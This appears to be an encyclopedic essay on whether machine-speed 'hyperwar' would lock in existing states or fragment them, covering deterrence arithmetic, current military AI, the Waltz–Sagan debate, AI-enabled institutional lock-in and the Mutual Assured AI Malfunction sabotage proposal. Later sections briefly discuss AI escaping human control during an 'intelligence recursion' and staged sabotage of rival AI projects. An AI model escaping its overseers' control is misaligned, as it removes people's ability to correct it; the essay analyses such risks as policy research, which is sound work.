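# Hyperwar as a deterrent: would the threat of machine-speed mutual destruction preserve existing states or break them up?

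## Hyperwar, deterrence and sovereignty

Hyperwar is war at machine speed, in which software does nearly all of the watching, deciding and shooting, and people do little beyond setting the aims. The soldiers and engineers who write about it mostly want to know how to win such a war, or at least avoid losing it. But if a hyperwar could ruin both sides before anyone could call it off, fear of it might keep the peace, as many people believe fear of nuclear war did between the United States and the Soviet Union. It might then also keep today's states in place.

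People disagree about that last step. On one view, hyperwar would deter attack so thoroughly that every existing state could feel secure and nobody could displace the present holders of power, a condition known as lock-in. On the opposite view, a deterrent that is both terrible and cheap would help anyone who wants a state of their own, leading to fragmentation, in which existing states divide into more and smaller sovereign units. Others doubt that any balance would last, because one power might get far enough ahead to disarm all the rest. Few of the strategists, economists, political theorists and AI policy analysts who argue these points use the word "hyperwar", and they do not always mean the same thing by "stable".

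### Allen and Husain's definition

The current meaning of "hyperwar" comes from *On Hyperwar*, a 2017 article by John R. Allen and Amir Husain in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. The article ties the word to automation and defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the observe-orient-decide-act loop. Allen is a retired Marine Corps general who commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan. Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board, so both men had a commercial interest in the future they described. They trace the word to the Second World War, when it conveyed the global spread of the fighting. Colonel Richard Szafranski of the U.S. Air Force also used it before them, in the title of his chapter "Parallel War and Hyperwar" in the collection *Battlefield of the Future*.

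John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, developed that loop, usually shortened to OODA. A fighter pilot sees another aircraft (observe), works out what it is and what it is about to do (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide) and flies it (act), after which the situation has changed and he has to look again. A pilot who completes the loop faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent has understood it. Husain points out in a later article, *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, that each phase contains smaller loops, so a whole war amounts to a vast number of perceptions, decisions and actions going on in parallel. Humans slow down every one of them because their attention is limited and they get tired. Without humans, a full cycle takes almost no time. Commanders would still supply the broad intent, but machines would plan, execute and adapt, making thousands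 of individual decisions without human approval.

Allen and Husain put as much weight on simultaneous action, which they call concurrency, as on speed. An army that is weaker overall can still win a local fight if it is stronger there for as long as the fight lasts. The hard part is computing where the enemy cannot reinforce in time, which units can get there, and who should shoot at what. In Husain's sketch, a machine would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, work out the balance of forces in each cell, and search for the plan that inflicts the most loss with the least exposure. A program could perhaps follow thousands of these balances as they shift from second to second, which no human staff could do, and it could order many small forces to gather, strike and scatter all at once.

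Skills would also be easy to copy, because a trained neural network can be moved to another machine as a file. An air force spends years and a great deal of money training one good pilot, and loses that investment if he dies. If a drone crashed, its owner would lose only the hardware. The same drone could also fly one mission as a specialist in destroying air defences and the next as a dogfighter, once its controller was swapped. In an interview with C4ISRNET in August 2017, Husain concluded that the American advantage from expensive training would shrink. He and Allen extended this reasoning to small states in 2018.

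To show how fast hyperwar would be, Allen and Husain describe two versions of an attack on an American guided-missile destroyer. In one, the ship has no AI to defend it. An unnoticed cyber intrusion blinds its sensors and locks its weapons. Then a swarm of autonomous craft attacks in waves, and the sailors in the combat information centre cannot make each decision in the second or less available. Within minutes, the wounded captain orders his crew to abandon ship. The other version takes place in May 2027 aboard a fictional USS *Infinity*. An AI defence defeats the intrusion within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow, and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain releases the ship's own swarm with a sweep of his hand in virtual reality, and the machines fight overhead. Some of the attackers get through and sailors die, but the ship survives. Afterwards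 the captain reflects that nearly every step that waited for a human had put the ship at risk.

These episodes are invented, so they are not evidence of what real swarms can do. They also leave out most of what a theory of deterrence would need, including who attacked, what the attacker hoped to gain, and how the United States responded. Allen and Husain advise the United States to invest so that its forces can act faster and in more places than an enemy can answer. They describe a way of fighting but do not consider whether two sides armed this way would refrain from attacking each other.

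### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A state that deters by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. A state that deters by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. If the *Infinity* deterred anybody, it would do so by denial. Nuclear missiles deter by punishment. Firing them in reply would not save the victim, but the prospect of such a reply makes a potential attacker expect to lose far more than it would gain.

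For punishment, the simplest condition is

p × D > G

where p is the probability that the victim retaliates, D is the damage that retaliation would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker stands to gain. All three are the attacker's own estimates, in some common unit. Suppose that a government values a neighbour's province at 40 and thinks that retaliation would cost it 500. If it puts the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent, the expected cost is 50 and it stays at home. At 5 per cent the expected cost is 25, and it attacks. The break-even point is 8 per cent, which is G divided by D. So a weapon that is dreadful enough can deter even when the attacker believes that the victim will probably not use it. Denial works on the other side of the inequality. If the invasion has only a one-in-four chance of taking the province, the expected gain drops from 40 to 10, and then even the 5 per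 cent chance of retaliation is enough.

This reasoning assumes that the attacking government makes this calculation and that the victim will know whom to hit. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, therefore affects p. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous can set p close to zero, however large D is. Most of all, p depends on whether the victim will have anything left to retaliate with.

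A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Missile submarines are the classic means, because an attacker cannot destroy them if it cannot find them. Two states are in mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. If each could destroy the other only by firing first, they are not in MAD, and each has good reason to fear that the other will strike.

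Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to strike first when war seems likely. The inequality above does not capture it, because it compares attacking with remaining at peace, and in a crisis the alternative to attacking may be an enemy attack. Suppose a state would lose 500 if the enemy struck first, but only 300 if it struck first itself and then suffered the enemy's remaining retaliation. In an ordinary year, it has no reason to accept a loss of 300 to prevent an attack that is not coming. But once its leaders put the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent, their expected loss from waiting exceeds 300, and they have a reason to strike first even if they have nothing to gain. The enemy can make the same calculation, and can guess that the state's leaders are making it too. The main benefit of a secure second-strike force is that it removes this incentive, by making a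 state's loss 500 no matter who starts the war.

Husain thinks hyperwar would change such calculations, but he does not work out in which direction. Asked by C4ISRNET about deterrence, he said that putting AI into the guidance of attacking missiles would change how many of them interceptors can be expected to stop, and therefore how large an arsenal must be to deter credibly. Presumably a smaller arsenal would then be enough, which helps the side that wants to retaliate. In his later article he asks readers to imagine an ocean in which submarines can no longer hide effectively. This would lower p, perhaps by a lot, for a country that keeps its deterrent at sea, and it would help the side that strikes first. These opposite effects are both conjectures about technology. The formula also has no term for the risk that machines acting at such speed might escalate a clash that no government intended.

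### Two meanings of "stable"

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory, recognised by outsiders or defended against them. A government can defend its authority without being widely recognised. Taiwan's government, for example, runs Taiwan and keeps armed forces to defend it, but only a small number of states recognise it diplomatically. A deterrent can protect a government's authority over its territory, but cannot by itself make other states recognise that government.

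People who say that deterrence would make the world stable may mean that there would be no major war, or that the list of sovereign states would stay the same. That list can change without a major war, and it can also survive one unchanged. The two claims are easy to confuse because conquest is the most familiar way for a state to disappear.

Czechoslovakia's politicians negotiated its peaceful split into two sovereign states at the end of 1992. Iran and Iraq, by contrast, fought from 1980 to 1988 and lost hundreds of thousands of people, but both states survived with much the same border between them.

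Deterrence theory bears far more directly on whether there is peace than on which states exist. The inequality describes an actor who might attack to gain something. It doesn't rule out a state breaking up through a vote, a bankruptcy or a mutiny. Anyone who predicts lock-in therefore has to show that fear would prevent war and, separately, that states at peace would hold together. Those who predict fragmentation can accept that fear prevents war. They may even build on it, since a government that wants to retake a breakaway province is another would-be attacker in the formula, and a province with a large enough D could deter it.

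### How much of the loop runs without people today

As far as the public record shows, no large war up to late 2026 has been a hyperwar in Allen and Husain's sense, but that record is patchy. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), militaries are building more autonomy into their systems, but published information often does not establish how large a part humans played in a given attack. Automation has advanced much further in some parts of the loop than in others.

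The automation of military observation is well advanced. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, and automatic target recognition was the chief priority among them, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026) ("The US intends to expand the use of AI in combat systems"), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. American intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects. The army plans to fit its future infantry fighting vehicle, the XM30, with sensors that find and track enemy drones in real time.

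The best-known tool for orienting is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and intelligence reports on one platform and marks possible targets on a digital map. The US military has used it for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting advanced decision-support systems of their own. *Report* adds that the US Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters.

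The decision to strike still formally belongs to people. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), in the Russian magazine Эксперт, describes Maven as leaving that decision to the operator, and US Central Command has insisted that humans made the final targeting decisions in Iran. This can be true even if people do only a small part of the work. American forces attacked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or about one every minute and a half. Many officers work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, but the pace helps explain why critics told a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). More time to decide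 also helps little if the information is wrong. Homeland Security News Wire recounts that the US military, with people in charge throughout, nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

In the acting phase, partial autonomy is easier to document than full autonomy. Anews defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Many drones are less autonomous. Эксперт relays a Reuters account of Ukrainian drones that lock on to a chosen target by camera and keep homing after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Эксперт is a Russian magazine covering Russia's own war, so its reporting calls for some care, but the limits it describes on the size of swarms today apply to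 any country's drones. These are congested radio links, limited on-board computing and a shortage of human attention. The shortage of attention also encourages autonomy, because an operator with more drones to control must leave decisions to the on-board software more often.

American policy is to go much further. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In this memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The memorandum also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth writes that the risks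 of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not quite do what people intend. The memorandum sets orders and deadlines but does not establish that any such system is in the field, and AI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, still describes Agent Network as development and experimentation.

The GAO's findings suggest that views are less settled among the people building these systems than in the memorandum. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed one official on each of the ten projects. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. These ten projects, some at an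 early stage, are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest.

No dedicated treaty reserves any of these decisions for humans, although the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as to any others. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two more years to draft an instrument, but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

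The decision to start a war is the one most clearly still left to humans. Husain told C4ISRNET in 2017 that it rests with people, and Hegseth's memorandum does not propose giving it to machines. Deterrence has to influence this decision because it works through a government's fear of the consequences, and it cannot stop a swarm that is already in the air.

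## The case that fear of mutual destruction protects existing states

The argument that hyperwar would keep today's states in place runs like this:

1. A hyperwar between major powers would ruin all of them.
2. Their leaders know this.
3. Conquest therefore no longer pays.
4. Since nobody can profit by conquest, borders freeze.
5. The powers that hold the deterrent keep everyone else from acquiring it.
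6. Today's powers therefore become permanent.

No single author defends all six claims. The claims that war would ruin everybody, that leaders know it and that conquest is no longer worthwhile are about peace, and they come from Cold War writing on nuclear weapons. The claims that the holders can shut others out and stay on top for good are about lock-in. They draw more on recent work on AI and on the history of non-proliferation (the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons). The claim that borders would freeze belongs to both groups, since frozen borders would result from peace and are also needed for lock-in. Someone can accept the part about peace and reject the rest, as the best-known defender of nuclear peace did.

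### Waltz on why conquest stops paying

Kenneth Waltz was an American political scientist who argued that states act as they do mostly because no world government protects them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) asked why the major states had gone 35 years without a general war, when only 21 years had separated the two world wars. He credited two changes. The first was that there were now only two great powers, so each knew whom to watch and did not have to guess what a coalition would do. The second was that both had nuclear weapons.

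Before nuclear weapons, governments often gambled on war. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they thought their forces were about equal. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, hoping for a series of events that was possible but not very likely. Waltz thought that leaders take such risks because defeat in a conventional war is usually distant and limited. They could lose everything in a nuclear war, so he thought they would not start one unless they were sure of success, which nobody can be. In 1962, for example, the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee 100 per cent. In the inequality p × D > G, the damage D is so large that even a small probability p of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Waltz suggested that a minor power might deter its enemies with ten real warheads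 and ten dummies, as long as they suspected that it had more.

He also thought that a deterrent removes some reasons for wanting land. A country that relies on retaliation does not need extra territory to fall back on, whereas one that plans to defend itself with conventional forces wants such territory and may attack a neighbour to get it. The defender also usually cares more about keeping a province than the attacker does about taking it, which makes the defender's threats easier to believe.

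How much of this applies to hyperwar depends on what the machines would destroy. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, because battleships have to fight other battleships. Better Soviet missiles did not make American missiles obsolete, because missiles did not have to fight each other. Waltz took this point from the strategist Bernard Brodie, and concluded that a force built only to punish, unlike one built to win battles, does not need to match the enemy's. The need to match encourages arms races. The swarms that Allen and Husain describe fight other swarms, so by Waltz's reasoning they are more like battleships than missiles, and two countries that relied on them would have strong reasons to race and to gamble.

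The argument for preservation therefore needs a different kind of hyperwar, in which enough machines survive a first strike to devastate the enemy's society, whether or not they win the battle. Such weapons are at least imaginable. The historian Niall Ferguson believes that AI could plainly become a weapon of mass destruction, and his *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, mentions lethal new pathogens and an all-out attack on the national payments system. But he is mostly warning about rogue regimes and criminals, and he does not show that a country hit first could reliably retaliate with the same weapons.

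### Would leaders know what they were risking?

Nuclear weapons make the damage from war unusually easy to foresee. Each warhead that gets through can badly damage at least one city, so a leader can expect disaster without knowing whether the number will be two or ten. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) reports that during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. That estimate could have been wrong by tens of millions without changing the decision not to strike first.

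Leaders would know much less about a rival's AI. Kissinger told an audience at MIT that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie (2024) expected countries and companies to stop publishing their research, and perhaps to publish false results. They also pointed out that it is hard to say who is ahead, because a bigger model is not always better and a single breakthrough could reverse the order.

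An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar point using the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. The arrival of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably leave no evidence as easy to collect.

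Waltz might answer that uncertainty deters, since he argued that an attacker holds back even if it thinks only that the victim may retaliate. But he meant uncertainty about p, the chance of retaliation, when D, the damage it would do, was known to be enormous. A government that does not know what the enemy's secret software can do is uncertain about D as well, so an optimistic general can assume that D is low more easily than he could when the enemy's warheads were visible.

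It is also unclear whether destruction would be mutual today. Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. In June 2026, he estimated that the United States would have such models at least six months before China did. He fears that China might respond by moving against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, before the United States could use its advantage. He wants the two countries to deliberately ease their rivalry through a détente built on AI arms control, because he thinks no stable balance exists yet. His paper therefore supports the preservation argument only as a hope for later.

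Kissinger was more confident that fear was already at work. He said that rivals like America and China had historically ended up fighting, but that mutual assured destruction and AI made this case different (Fortune, 2023). Since both countries have nuclear weapons, it is hard to tell how much AI adds to the fear.

### From peace to fixed borders

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, made the link between nuclear peace and the status quo most explicit. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once each superpower can destroy the other, neither can protect itself by winning on the battlefield. The two should then remain at peace, crises should be rare, and the status quo should be fairly easy to maintain. A state that wants to change a border has to make the first dangerous move, while the state that holds the land can wait.

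Waltz saw the same pattern in Cold War Europe, where not even a skirmish had broken out along the line between East and West. But he argued that a deterrent does not reliably protect land unless it is plainly the defender's own, and he doubted that a nuclear threat could protect the territories Israel had occupied. He also thought a deterrent was much less useful against internal factions than against outside attack, and asked whom anyone would aim the weapons at in a struggle for power at home. On his account, then, a deterrent helps protect a settled border from foreign armies but does little to hold a divided country together.

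Even settled borders may be open to small attacks. The political scientist Glenn Snyder observed in the 1960s that if both sides feel safe from total war, each may feel freer to fight a minor one. Later writers called this the stability–instability paradox. It arises because p, the chance of retaliation, depends on the size of the provocation. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would cause a loss of 500 was enough to protect a province worth 40. Now suppose that the province consists of ten districts worth 4 each, and the attacker thinks there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that seizing one on the border would start a ruinous war. The expected loss is 2.5, less than the district is worth, so the attacker goes ahead, and the same reasoning could lead it to take the rest of the province one district at a time.

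Drawing on the work of Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that China could, without any shooting, assert a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist. Few governments would risk mutual destruction over customs duties, even though collecting them is part of being sovereign.

Hyperwar could leave even more room for small wars. Kissinger and colleagues imagine conflicts in which machines do most of the fighting and take most of the losses, making war less deadly but perhaps no less decisive. A government might accept losing 500 drones over a hill when it would hesitate to lose 500 soldiers.

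Defenders of deterrence reply that small wars stay small. Waltz accepted that great powers can fight where little is at stake, as the United States did in Vietnam, but argued that the risk of retaliation rises as an attacker gets closer to something its opponent considers vital. In the example, the chance of retaliation would rise above half a per cent as the attacker took one district after another. He also thought that states that can make only small gains have little reason to fight.

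The 1999 war between India and Pakistan counts against the claim that nuclear states do not fight, but it counts less against the claim that their borders hold. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Sagan, in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, asked whether the tests would bring stability or nuclear war. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized heights near Kargil. The war that followed killed many hundreds of soldiers, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line, Pakistan withdrew, and the line stayed where it was.

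### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is Waltz's best-known critic. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the book in which the two debate the matter, Sagan contends that new nuclear states lack adequate control over their weapons, though he does not claim that their leaders are irrational. He starts from the premise, stated in an abstract on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than states and statesmen, control nuclear weapons. A theory about what a sensible state would do can therefore be wrong even if all the leaders are sensible.

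Stanford University's *Organization Theory and Nuclear Proliferation*, a course outline of his argument, gives some of the reasons. Organisations follow routines that may not fit the situation, settle for solutions that are good enough, and filter the information that reaches their leaders. Their parts compete and pursue their own interests. Officers may also favour offensive plans, and a new nuclear state may have no civilians able to overrule them.

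Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. One night in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. No leader had misjudged the damage a war would do, and p × D > G held throughout.

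Waltz had answered much of this in advance. He wrote that small arsenals are easier to look after than large ones, and that any country able to build a bomb has experts who can look after it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept control of their weapons even when the weapons were crude and relations were at their worst. Unstable governments would struggle to finish a long weapons programme. Soldiers, he thought, often dislike uncertainty more than civilians do. In his view, peace requires only that leaders don't want to run catastrophic risks, even if they aren't perfectly rational.

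These are fair points about what leaders want, but they are weaker against an accident nobody wanted, such as the one in Wisconsin. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. This matters for lock-in because even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a disastrous failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 61 per cent, so half a century of peace is not surprising. The chance of getting through 500 years is under 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but a record of 80 years cannot rule it out, and an arrangement meant to be permanent needs a far lower yearly risk.

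Waltz also argued that a failure of deterrence need not end the world. If minor powers used their nuclear weapons, the great powers would have strong reasons to stay out, and a few explosions would probably make everyone more cautious. He admitted, though, that the existence of some states would be at stake, which is a problem for anyone using his theory to argue that existing states would survive.

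### Keeping the club closed

Waltz does not support lock-in. He expected a world of ten, twelve or perhaps eighteen nuclear states, and thought a gradual spread was better than a rapid one or none. He considered American policy against proliferation mistaken. If more states got the bomb, more could defend themselves without depending on a superpower. This might help existing states survive, but it would weaken the strongest states' hold over the others.

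He thought very few states could become great powers, since that takes an enormous economy as well as bombs. In 1981 he believed the United States and the Soviet Union would remain great powers for a long time. The Soviet Union broke up ten years later with its huge arsenal intact.

The best model for a closed club is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The five have reduced some arsenals but have not given them up, so in practice the treaty has preserved the privilege of the states that tested before the cutoff date.

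Kissinger and Allison explain that the superpowers, though bitter enemies, cooperated to stop the bomb spreading because each felt threatened by other states acquiring it, including its rival's neighbours and clients. They also describe how the United States promised to protect allies to persuade them not to build bombs of their own. Waltz agreed that a guarantee, especially one backed by American troops, was the strongest means of persuasion, but doubted that America would want to take on many such commitments.

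By Kissinger and Allison's count, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. With four new holders in more than half a century, nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. But they have spread, even though making them requires rare materials and large, visible factories.

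States can also keep a newcomer out by attacking its programme. Waltz thought this was rarely worth the trouble. He judged that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more careful to hide their efforts. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal gives sabotage a much larger role.

Several writers now want a similar club for AI. Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China could train the most advanced models, which gave them a brief chance to agree on limits. Ferguson goes further and proposes that the two countries use their duopoly to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

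But AI is harder to contain. Kissinger and Allison note that private companies lead its development, that software is much harder to count than warheads, and that the technology changes too fast for negotiations that take decades. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can regulate them. Ferguson himself reports Anthropic's estimate that others, including the makers of freely available models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

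Advanced chips are the best hope for anyone who wants to limit which states have advanced AI, because they are physical objects and few factories can make them. According to Ferguson, Anthropic has urged Washington to use export controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Even a two-year lead would be far from permanent. Anthropic's plan would also exclude China, whereas Ferguson wants China to help exclude other states.

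Some analysts reject a bargain altogether, including Dodge and Hochberg in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). In a summary of that paper, Hochberg argues that any great power will need its own advanced AI, for its economy and for war. If other governments agree, they will have a strong reason to stay out of any treaty that puts them in the lower class.

### How AI could make institutions last

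Even a closed club might not last, because its members can decay from within. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove these causes of change.

Their argument starts with the fact that digital information can last almost indefinitely if someone keeps many copies and regularly corrects the errors in them. People could store an institution's goals this way. Written goals need interpretation, as any constitution does, so people could also store an AI system that understood what the founders meant. In hard cases, the institution could run a fresh copy of that system, which would judge much as the original would have a thousand years earlier. Other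 AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers. If those systems were reliably loyal, there would be no succession crises or mutinies.

Outside enemies could still destroy such an institution. But Finnveden and his co-authors argue that it could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is technically feasible, but do not say that it is likely. It would also require AI that reliably does what its makers intend.

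Fear of hyperwar might protect governments from outside attack. Two or three powers could each run a government that never weakened from within, while none dared attack the others. But each would still have to avoid the accidents that worry Sagan, and for much longer than 80 years. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that fear of nuclear destruction can't be a permanent basis for order, and that nuclear powers need to build trust. AI that made governments permanent could make trust easier to build if they started out friendly, but it might also preserve any hostility they started with.

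The institutions that lasted might not be today's states, either. Kissinger and colleagues think that if governments keep control of AI, they could end up in "hegemonic stasis", with one power permanently on top, or in a new balance among states. They also imagine alliances of companies taking over the work of governments, and small groups using freely available AI to provide for and defend themselves.

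## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Waltz wrote about states that already had the bomb and deterred each other by threatening to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a kind of deterrence that would begin earlier, while the decisive weapon is still being built. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google who had written about AI with Kissinger, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time. The paper argues that any state trying to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and it calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD. The paper is about the race to superintelligence rather than combat at machine speed, but whoever won that race could probably win a hyperwar too.

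### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

If the United States built a superintelligence and kept it under control, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry more about the head start in inventing weapons than about any one weapon. If some of these inventions neutralised other countries' nuclear forces, the United States would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or dominate all rivals without unacceptable losses. Washington might promise Russia never to use this advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards.

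If the Americans lost control of the AI they had built, everyone would be in danger, including America's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this risk is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors and people barely supervise them. They think a recursion is also the most likely way for one country to leap far ahead.

A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know how the project would turn out, so the argument depends less on any one view of AI. A Chinese official can fear American domination while thinking that talk of AI escaping human control is nonsense, and an ally can worry about an escape even if it trusts Washington.

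Waiting would be a poor response, as a formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worth trying only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. Take D as 500 and I as 10. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, winning must be worth 520. With a one-in-ten chance, it must be worth 4,600, and few prizes are. The alternative is to wait, which costs almost nothing because a secure second-strike force keeps a patient state safe.

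In the model's race to AGI, a state that waits has no such protection. It is at the leader's mercy if the leader succeeds and shares in the ruin if the leader fails, so both sides have a reason to race. Under MAIM, the state that is behind could sabotage the leader's project instead of racing.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of escalating responses. A state would start with espionage, since it has to know what its rival is building. It could then covertly sabotage the training of a model, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres. If these fail, it could physically attack the data centres or the power plants that supply them. The most extreme response would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

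In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja judged that leading AI projects were vulnerable to all of this. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is hard to hide underground. Security at most laboratories was lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

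The most dangerous saboteur might be a country with little AI of its own, rather than the United States or China, the usual pair in these discussions. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China would have less reason to attack because it could still hope to catch up.

States could do all this without any agreement, and the proposal is partly a prediction that they will. The rest is advice on making the standoff less likely to end in war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to declare their escalation ladders, meaning the responses they would use, in order from mild to severe, and what would provoke each one. A government that suffers a small cyberattack would then know what was coming next and could still back down.

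*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that a missile strike on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a general war. It argues that governments should avoid protecting their projects too well, since a data centre inside a mountain would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. This is an odd request to make of a country that has just spent billions on the equipment inside, but it has a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to the other's retaliation.

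The most ambitious condition is transparency. Inspectors could visit data centres, and chips could report their location. An AI system might read a project's code and report to the rival only whether the project complied with the rules, so neither country would have to reveal its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand such access.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

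MAD threatens whole populations, while MAIM mostly threatens computers. This ought to make MAIM's threat easier to believe, because a leader who would hesitate to destroy a city might readily sabotage a training run. But it also makes the threat less frightening, because a rich country can recover from losing a data centre.

The two threats also differ in timing. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a saboteur under MAIM acts before the rival's superintelligence exists and needs no second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They accept that MAIM does not meet the usual conditions for nuclear deterrence, but think critics are wrong to judge it by those conditions.

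The comparison with Iran is less reassuring than MAIM's proponents suggest. MAD succeeds only if nobody ever carries out the threat, but states might have to carry out MAIM's threat repeatedly. Waltz thought Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 taught Arab governments to hide their nuclear efforts. And a target with nuclear weapons, such as the United States or China, can respond to a strike on its data centres with a far worse attack.

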